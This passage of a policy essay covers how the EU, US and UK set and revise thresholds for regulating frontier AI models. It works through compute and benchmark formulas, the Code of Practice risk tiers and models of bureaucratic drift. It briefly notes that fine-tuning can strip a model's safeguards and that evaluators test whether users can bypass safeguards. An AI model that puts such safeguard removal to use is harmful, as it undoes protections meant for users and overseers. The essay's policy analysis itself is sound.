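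This leaves the test itself. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. One of the resulting studies, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, turns the phrase into a score. Its worked example uses four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics and programming. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that here finds the combination of results that best accounts for the differences among more than 30 models. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

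Score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25,

where K is the result for general knowledge (on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro), S for science (GPQA-diamond), M for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and P for programming (HumanEval).

A hypothetical model with results of 0.70, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.85 would score about 0.87. This is below the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, so the hypothetical model would not count as having high-impact capabilities. If its result on the science questions rose from 0.45 to 0.50, it would score about 1.04 and would count.

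The choice of reference model determines how many models the test covers. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o only as an illustration and leave the choice to the enforcement authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk. If the authority chose a stronger model, the test would no longer cover models that scored between that one and GPT-4o. The researchers also want the authority to update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. In May 2025, they already suspected that leading models had become too good at HumanEval for it to distinguish between them. They expect the updates to raise the threshold, since lowering it would be "counter-intuitive" when the best models keep improving.

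The score measures general ability, as the Act's definition requires, but not danger. For this reason, another study from the same collection, the Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes pairing capability triggers with safety benchmarks. None of these proposals represents the Commission's position, and the Commission had not adopted any benchmark by delegated act when it issued its guidelines. A developer could calculate its compute and collect its test results, but it had no official pass mark for judging whether those results were low enough.

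### What counts as a general-purpose model, and as a new one

The Commission also had to decide which models count as "general-purpose", because the Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to those models. The Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but doesn't specify how to measure either. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters qualify if they were trained on a large amount of data.

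The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened a consultation on draft guidelines in April 2025. The draft set the training-compute indicator for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP, and the Commission raised it to 10^23 in the final version (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). A model is now presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

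The change turns on what "a large amount of data" means. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For a model with a billion parameters, the two figures imply

10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens.

The European Commission replaced its earlier figure and gave its reason in a footnote. Several of the smaller models behind that figure were research projects by non-commercial groups, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Others can check that reason even if they disagree with the new figure.

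The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. It describes nine models that fall outside the category, and six of them meet the indicator. One took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. The guidelines let the facts override the indicator, either to include a model or to exclude it. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) proposes measuring generality directly. The Commission prefers compute because many small companies have to check whether the law applies to them, and compute is fairly easy to estimate. The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

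The Act also doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. The Commission says they do only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Orrick notes that the draft rule was broader and that the final version applies only to downstream companies. Further work by the original developer counts as part of the same model.

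The criterion is a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. With a fixed number, large models would have looked heavily modified after modest changes.

But a modification can be dangerous even if it uses little compute. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards may take a tiny fraction of its original compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite 2025 estimates that post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, consumed 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. At 20 percent, post-training takes a quarter as much compute as everything before it, so a company could repeat all of it on someone else's model and stay below a third of the original compute.

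The Commission concedes that few modifications may now meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It reasons that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This reasoning works better for a developer that controls access to its model than for one that has published the model for anyone to download.

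The 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to stand. A legal update from Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, which would suggest a new edition, but the year is probably a misprint. The Commission's web page gives the date as July 18, 2025, and Mayer Brown mentions no change to either criterion.

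### The Code of Practice and the documents that interpret it

The developer of a model in the systemic-risk group must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act doesn't say how much risk may remain. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) is the main attempt to work this out. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, as they recount in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, and published the final version on July 10, 2025.

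The Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Developers that don't sign have to explain instead how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the drafters ensured that developers would assess some of these harms and left each developer to identify the rest.

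For each risk, the developer writes its own dangerous-capability thresholds. It defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. In an invented example, a model in the lowest biological tier might offer no more help than a search engine, one in the middle tier might help a novice with a single difficult step, and one in the highest might guide a novice through the whole process. One developer could refuse to release a model in the middle tier, while another could release it with safeguards.

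ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a critique from a Dutch AI policy organisation, objects that letting developers declare some systemic risks "acceptable" adds a category that the Act doesn't contain. It also argues that the drafting relied heavily on existing corporate practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) complains that the Code requires measurable tiers and limits on unacceptable risk but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system. Companies also objected, among other things, that draft requirements for outside evaluators' access went far beyond existing practice.

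ALLAI's objection is only partly right. A duty to mitigate a risk doesn't require eliminating it, so somebody has to decide when the mitigation is sufficient, but the Act didn't require that to be the developer. There is a case for letting each developer set its own tiers while testing methods remain unsettled. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may initially use inconsistent methods and says that it may work towards a common approach. If it does, the case for company-specific tiers would weaken, and common tiers would be the natural next step.

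The Code also has a shorter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can then skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation. This saves developers from repeating a full assessment for every minor release. Medical device regulators have long approved products by a similar comparison. The Code generally requires the reference model to have been through the full process itself, which limits the danger that small differences will add up over a long series of models.

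The benchmark condition works only if the benchmarks are hard enough to distinguish the models. If both models answer 99 percent of the questions correctly, the comparison can't reveal that one has become much more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues would exclude any benchmark on which the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and a similar rule would help here.

In October 2026 the European Commission published further interpretive guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report explains how to read Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Part of the commitment requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The report interprets these terms as lawyers interpret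 statutes, by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and uses the results to produce recommendations and a detailed checklist.

A company that follows the checklist is therefore following a report on a voluntary code, which in turn addresses a duty in the Act. This sequence doesn't change any threshold, and the guidance may well be useful. But a compliance department may treat the report as the law because it is the only one of the three documents with a checklist. Commitment 8 can also affect thresholds indirectly, since the people it makes responsible may decide when a model has reached a tier.

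In the United States, evaluation guidance has had less legal weight. In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI centre now called CAISI, issued a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The draft recommends that developers decide for themselves what level of misuse risk would be unacceptable and measure their models against it. This resembles the Code's risk tiers, but the guidance is voluntary and following it doesn't demonstrate compliance with any equivalent of the AI Act. Legislators chose to have developers write their own thresholds in California's SB 53, and would do the same if the FRONTIER Act passes, whereas in the EU the Code's drafters made that choice.

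### When gap-filling becomes departure

An agency can fill a gap in the law without drifting from its mandate, so it is more useful to ask whether the new criterion serves the law's stated purpose, whether anyone can review it, and who gains from it.

The 10^23 indicator serves its purpose fairly well. One aim of the rules for general-purpose models is to give companies that build on a model the information they need about it. A developer whose model is wrongly included has to produce some documentation, and the guidelines allow it to show that the model is too narrow. The one-third rule is weaker because it is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's risk, yet it would miss most of those that need little compute. The rule is "indicative", so the Commission can depart from it. If the Commission never did so, even for a modification that had plainly made a model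 more dangerous, it would be following the indicator at the expense of its purpose.

The counting rules are harder to review. To raise the 10^25 threshold, the Commission needs a delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council can object. But it can change what counts towards that threshold by amending its guidelines, which neither can veto. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so most developers will follow them without waiting for a judgment. A developer that the Commission classifies also receives a decision it can contest. When the guidelines leave a model out, there may be no decision to contest, although the scientific panel can issue an alert and downstream companies can complain. Mistakes that make the rules too narrow are therefore likely to meet less resistance than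 mistakes that make them too broad.

Small developers benefited when the Commission raised the draft indicator to 10^23, and companies that modify other people's models benefit from the one-third rule. These benefits alone are weak evidence of capture, because the Act also aims to promote innovation. The Commission also went against developers' interests by making them count discarded synthetic data, putting the burden of proof on them, and refusing to let safeguards exempt a model. A captured regulator would probably have been more generous on at least one of these points.

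Companies are most likely to depart from the law, rather than just fill its gaps, when they write their own risk tiers, because they gain directly from lenient ones. Outsiders can't yet tell how strictly the AI Office reviews these tiers. Its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The best evidence will come when a developer's model reaches a tier the developer had called unacceptable. The developer might redefine the tier because it has learned from new experiments that the old test exaggerated the danger. But if it redefines the tier just before a launch, with no new evidence, and the AI Office accepts the change, the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk will in practice require only that developers describe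 it.

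## Observation of AI bodies: how their mandates have changed since 2023

Three public bodies have tested frontier models, or prepared to, for long enough to have a track record: the American centre best known as CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the European Commission's AI Office. Only the AI Office enforces a law on frontier models. The American and British governments set up their institutes without a statute and have rewritten their tasks without one, so it is often unclear what their drift should be measured against.

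### The United States: from a published number to a classified test

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce broad power over reporting thresholds. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but could raise or lower the thresholds.

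Besides its general placeholder of 10^26 FLOP, the order set one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to reach the general threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, so it could cover narrow models that might be dangerous at a small scale. The protein model ESM3 used ten times as much compute as the biological threshold, but it falls below the EU's compute threshold.

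The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He then issued a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and called for an "AI Action Plan" (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the Biden administration's last days, also had a 10^26 threshold, which Commerce could have raised or lowered (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so both thresholds ended before anyone had adjusted them.

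The AI Safety Institute outlasted the executive order it was meant to serve. The government created it in November 2023 to support the tasks that the order gave to the Commerce Department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute's strategic vision, which Commerce released in May 2024, started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes a remit that included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute set out to solve mostly scientific problems. MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils Vision for New AI Safety Institute* lists among them a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods.

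In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* does not mention individual rights or public safety. It instructs CAISI to focus its national-security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also adds tasks not suggested in the 2024 principles: serving as industry's main point of contact in government, assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems, and helping guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

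For anyone setting thresholds, "demonstrable" may be the most important word in the new mission. The 2023 order had required developers to report tests of whether a model might replicate itself, a risk that nobody had demonstrated in the field. If evaluators wait for a demonstration, they may not start testing for such an ability until a model already has it. But the word could just mean that a test must be able to detect the risk, which is reasonable to ask of a measurement body.

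Lutnick changed the institute's mandate openly. He had authority over the institute, published its new tasks and gave as his reason that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security.

CAISI's testing seems to have changed less than its mission. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. It had also renegotiated earlier agreements with companies to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists among its recent work, fits the new interest in foreign systems. By then CAISI was describing its priorities in commercial and strategic terms. A March presentation from NIST (2026) lists five focus areas,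 including secure deployment, the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and competition with China, but not the measurement of dangerous capabilities.

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, the job of deciding which models the government should examine before release. Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber capabilities, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, and others from the Department of War as appropriate. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and although it gives the Secretary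 of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, a consulting role in the section as a whole, it doesn't list the Secretary among the officials consulted on which models qualify.

Learning from new evidence explains part of the shift towards cyber capabilities, but not why biology disappeared. SiliconANGLE (2026) links the order's definition to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had previewed in April and which, by the company's account, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. A protein model like ESM3 would have come under the 2023 order because of the data and compute used to train it, but the 2026 process would cover it only if it were also good at hacking.

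The new threshold measures what a model can do, so it is better targeted than the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the public can't see it. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a developer can ask whether its model is covered. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House completed the accompanying framework on August 3 without disclosing the document or the testing metrics. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the NSA doubled the difficulty of its benchmark next year, developers might find out, but nobody else could easily tell.

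Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the section as authorizing a licensing scheme. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE relays. The shorter period benefits developers, which is consistent with industry influence. But if companies did secure the change, they influenced the president's staff before the NSA had a mandate to depart from.

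### Export controls and the sidelining of CAISI

Soon after the voluntary process began, the government used a compulsory power instead. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring access by foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said it shut the models down because enforcing the ban user by user was too complex. Fable returned weeks later with new guardrails, after private talks with the White House. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

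The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision about Anthropic, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved. CAISI staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. The article attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

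Cato similarly says that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation, and that the claim that users could bypass Fable's safeguards came from a private company. Cato opposes government pre-approval of AI models, while Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI, so their agreement makes this account somewhat more credible, though both depend partly on press reports.

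This doesn't fit neatly under any of the headings for drift. The June order's ban on licensing applies only to the section that contains it, so the export controls didn't breach it. The controls are closer to what Galvin and Hacker call conversion, in which officials use an existing rule for a new purpose. They also resemble coalitional drift, because the officials responsible were political appointees and White House staff. There is little sign that CAISI's specialists wanted the models blocked or that anyone needed their agreement. The government didn't publish a dangerous-capability threshold that Fable had crossed, so outsiders can't check whether the new guardrails brought it back below one.

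The same people, or at least others in the same administration, had been interfering with CAISI itself for months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's head after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Fall and Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, left soon afterwards.

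Nobody rewrote the 2025 task list to make these changes. CAISI still officially led the government's unclassified evaluations, but it had lost its chosen director and could no longer publish its results. That looks like coalitional drift, although the politicians involved belonged to the administration that had written the task list a year earlier. It fits McCubbins and colleagues' warning about pressure from within the original coalition. CAISI was also easy to weaken, because it had little funding (about $15 million for the year, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer) and nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to it.

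Congress could make the centre more secure, but not all of its proposals give the centre a role. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, authorises $20 million a year and expires after five years. Within 180 days of enactment, the centre would have to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system" based on the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. It could then update the definition as its director saw fit.

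The bill gives the expert body a very free hand to change the definition, since it sets no number and doesn't restrict the direction of change. Too broad a definition would do almost no harm to developers and would mostly add to the centre's own workload. The bill gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, leaves evaluations voluntary, and prevents any level of government from using the information that companies provide to regulate the related activity.

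The bill would guarantee the director a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and allow direct submissions to the National Security Council. These provisions would have made it harder to exclude CAISI from the Fable decision, but no harder to overrule it. Publication of evaluations would remain optional, so the bill wouldn't prevent another halt like the one in June.

Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced a rival bill on November 10 that would strengthen the NSA instead. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before deploying it, and could generally deploy it only after implementing the agency's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could deploy the model. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, restoring some of what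 the June order left out.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If one of these bills becomes law in the next Congress, an opposition majority will have written much of the mandate and Trump's appointees will carry it out. Coalitional drift would then be easier to identify than it is now, because researchers could compare the agency's conduct with a statute.

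NIST's website gives the centre yet another name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its statement of purpose opens with the 2025 wording, except that "SI systems" replaces "AI systems". The new name alone is poor evidence that the centre's mandate has changed.

### The United Kingdom: a narrower remit and a stronger institute

The British institute also changed its name, but the government was more explicit about what it was dropping. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate advanced models. Its founding plan covered harms to society, the security of AI systems, loss of control, and capabilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. On February 14, 2025, seven months after Labour took office, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said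 the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

This was another open mandate change by ministers, and Parliament had no part in it because there was no statute to amend. The institute's publications suggest that its work changed only modestly. In May 2024 it had reported tests of five models' cyber skills, their chemical and biological knowledge, their ability to act as agents, and how easily users could bypass their safeguards. All of these fit the later security remit. After the renaming, its researchers still studied some broader social effects, such as how chatbots change people's political opinions, the subject of a large experiment published in *Science* in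 December 2025. The institute also began funding outside research on how to keep advanced AI under control.

According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so both institutes depend on politicians' goodwill, which a later British government could withdraw as easily as the Trump administration did.

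### The European Union: a threshold that has not moved

The EU legislature did give the Commission a threshold to maintain. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the 10^25 FLOP figure in line with the state of the art. The Commission hadn't changed the figure by July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act.

The Commission knew that the compute threshold was becoming outdated. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that the news service MLex had seen. The Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that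 the Commission hadn't committed to one.

Revising the number before the criteria would be risky. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, models below that level would lose the presumption of systemic risk, and it would have to designate the dangerous ones individually. The criteria guide those designations, so leaving them for later would weaken the process just when more models needed it.

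Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast shows roughly how fast the threshold is losing its original effect. They estimate that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306), up from about 30 when they wrote. They expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, up from two.

They begin with the total compute that the world will spend on AI. One earlier analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. They give the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one:

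0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1.

They assume that 40 percent of this compute goes into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. The rest goes into running models and research experiments. They must also estimate the largest single model's share of training compute, because this determines where the frontier is. In past years that share was mostly between 10 and 50 percent. They widen the range to 5 to 50 percent when testing their method on earlier years, and adjust it again for the forecast because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale.

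Finally, they divide the compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, when model size rose tenfold, the total compute used for models of that size rose by a factor of about 8 to 12.6. If the factor is exactly 10, every tenfold band of model sizes contains about the same number of models, because each model in the higher band uses ten times as much compute and the band has ten times as much in total. Every time the frontier advances tenfold, another full band moves above any fixed threshold. At fourfold growth a year, this happens about every 20 months.

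This is why the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster and faster, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A threshold set relative to the largest run would have covered roughly the same number of new models each year without being updated. It would also have stopped covering older models as the frontier advanced, even if they were still dangerous.

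The true count may well be higher than 165, because Epoch's database includes only models that are notable in some way, such as being widely cited or costing more than $1 million to train. It misses more models far below the frontier than near it, and a 10^25 model will probably be far below the frontier by 2028. The figure also leaves out companies that modify other people's models. On the other hand, it includes models that developers never offer in Europe and some that may not count as general-purpose. The forecasting model is fitted to data that stop in 2023, so it can't reflect later changes in how developers divide their compute between training and other uses.

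Even a much smaller number would strain the AI Office. Its powers to demand documents and access to models began on August 2, 2026, and its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size would have outnumbered the known models above the threshold in spring 2025. With 165 models, there would be more than four per staff member.

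This is policy drift, because the rule stays the same while the group it covers changes from a few leading systems to a large and partly outdated collection. Whether the Commission is also drifting from its mandate depends on why it hasn't acted. It may want to give developers a stable rule while enforcement begins, and Bertuzzi identifies a tension between adaptability and legal predictability. It may also lack the staff to do the review, or prefer to keep more companies under its authority. Industry capture is the least likely explanation, because an outdated threshold imposes duties on more and more developers, who would mostly gain from a higher one.

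### Who caused the changes

The table classifies each of these changes by who made it.

| Date | Change | Decided by | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce loses its power to define reporting thresholds | President | Open mandate change |
| February 2025 | UK institute drops bias and free speech and adds crime | Ministers | Open mandate change |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI, with fewer risks to assess and new commercial tasks | Commerce Secretary | Open mandate change |
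| April to June 2026 | CAISI loses its new director and stops publishing assessments | White House and other officials | Closest to coalitional drift |
| June 2026 | NSA receives the power to set a classified cyber threshold | President | Open mandate change, partly after new evidence |
| June 2026 | Early access falls from 90 days in draft to 30 | White House | Drafting of a mandate, with possible industry influence |
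| June 2026 | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Commerce, under pressure from the White House | Conversion of an old power, close to coalitional drift |
| Up to July 2026 | EU threshold stays at 10^25 as more models pass it | Commission, by not acting | Policy drift |

None of these changes began with the scientists who test the models. In the United States, politicians removed one of these scientists, stopped the others from publishing and apparently gave their evaluation of Fable little weight. In Europe, experts asked for a new threshold, but the European Commission did not commit to one. The evidence so far suggests that the officials who oversee the experts are a more likely source of change than the experts themselves.

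The table has no clear case of bureaucratic drift. The closest is the NSA, whose deputy director is the official in the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The June order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA would exceed that purpose if it used its classified benchmark to bring in every model it was curious about. But the deputy director's wish isn't a policy, and "all" may only have meant all the models that qualify.

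Expert drift would also be harder to see than any of the changes in the table. Presidential orders and ministers' announcements of new names are public, but an evaluator who tries less hard to make a model reveal its abilities leaves little public trace. Two models could receive different verdicts because the testers spent a week on one and a day on the other. There have been no new CAISI assessments to check for this since June 2026, and the NSA's benchmark is secret.

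The record is short as well. By late 2026 the three bodies had existed for about nine years between them. Suppose that experts in each body caused a visible departure from its mandate once every six years on average, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in nine years would be

e^(−9/6) ≈ 0.22,

so a clean record would be unsurprising even if experts drifted at that rate. This calculation is generous, because it counts about six years from the American and British institutes, which never had the power to set a binding threshold. The EU's threshold is the only one in the group that a legislature enacted and told a body to keep up to date. Nobody has yet seen the Commission revise it, so there is no revision whose direction, reasons or beneficiaries one could examine.

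## Formal theory: why an expert body might leave its mandate

Since the 1980s, political scientists have modelled how an agency's experts might pull policy away from its mandate. In their models, staff with the same opinions can move policy a long way under some legal arrangements and hardly at all under others.

### Principals, agents and the cost of a correction

Delegation has drawbacks for the principal even when it works. *The Political Economy of Law*, a survey by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (writing as McNollgast) that builds on their 1987 and 1989 articles, divides these drawbacks into two kinds. Agency costs are what the principal spends on managing the agent, including its salary. Agency losses are what the principal suffers when the agent makes a choice the principal would not have made.

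The principal loses when the agent can act without the principal's informed consent, the two want different things, and the principal can't easily reverse the action. If any condition is missing, the agent's opinions matter much less. The EU's scientific panel can't act alone, and ministers could rewrite the tasks of CAISI and the British institute without a vote. The theory therefore predicts little expert drift in all three bodies, and the absence of drift is poor evidence of how the same people would behave if their decisions were binding.

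McNollgast thinks expertise is often overstated as a reason agencies are hard to reverse, because legislators can also get technical advice from their staff, constituents and interest groups. But gathering and checking that advice takes time, and in the United States a correction normally needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree, so an agency can usually prevent one by keeping any of the three happy.

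### A law at 40 and an agency at 70

In a simple hypothetical, AI policy ranges in strictness from 0, which leaves developers alone, to 100, which bans new frontier models. Congress enacts a law at 40. The House prefers 30, the Senate prefers 50, and the agency that administers the law prefers 70. Each wants policy as close as possible to its own number. The example leaves out the president for now, and the agency's choice stands unless both chambers pass a new law.

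If the agency went straight to 70, it would end up with a weaker policy than it started with. The Senate would prefer anything between 30 and 70 to 70, so a House that wrote the bill could get a law just above 30.

If the agency sets policy at 50, Congress will not reverse it. The House would prefer a lower number, but the Senate blocks any change because 50 is its ideal. The same holds for every point from 30 to 50, since a move in either direction makes one chamber worse off. The agency therefore picks 50, the point in that range nearest to 70. This is bureaucratic drift, because policy has moved ten points from the enacted bargain while Congress stayed the same.

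Now suppose that elections move the House to 45 and the Senate to 65. The safe range becomes 45 to 65, and the agency can set 65, although neither the law nor the agency's opinions have changed. The extra fifteen points are coalitional drift, because they became available when a new coalition replaced the one that passed the law. Horn and Shepsle raised this danger in a commentary published with McCubbins and colleagues' 1989 article, arguing that an enacting coalition also has to protect its deal from later coalitions. *A Race for the Regs* cites Shepsle's 1992 work on the subject for the term "bureaucratic drift".

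The division into ten points and fifteen depends on the order of events. Suppose the agency had no aims of its own and would have stayed at 40. After the elections, both chambers would find 40 too lax and could agree on anything from 45 to 50. The elections alone would therefore explain only five to ten points, and the other fifteen to twenty would require an agency that likes strict rules. Depending on the order assumed, a critic could blame either the voters or the agency for most of the move to 65.

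A president can widen the agency's range. If the president preferred 60 in the original example, the agency could set 60 and rely on a veto to protect it. If two-thirds of each chamber were willing to override the veto to cut back anything above 55, the agency would have to settle for 55.

The same preferences give a different result under the EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold. If Parliament is at 30, the Council at 50, the Commission at 70 and the current rule at 40, Parliament would object to anything stricter and the Council to anything laxer, so the Commission can't change the rule. Both chambers of Congress must agree to stop a US agency, but either Parliament or the Council can block the Commission alone. The EU's procedure is therefore better at preventing bureaucratic drift than policy drift. It can't fully explain why the 10^25 FLOP threshold hasn't changed, though,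 because the Commission hasn't adopted a change for either institution to reject.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary relax the coverage thresholds but not tighten them. An Under Secretary who wanted to move policy from 40 to 70 would have to leave it at 40, while one who wanted to move it to 10 could relax the thresholds until it reached 30. The House would then block any attempt to reverse the change.

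### How procedures restrain an agency

Because it is so hard to reverse what an agency has done, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue, legislators try to prevent drift through the agency's procedures. One method is to have other people monitor the agency. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast contrast "police patrols", in which legislators look for misconduct themselves, with "fire alarms", in which they wait for someone to complain.

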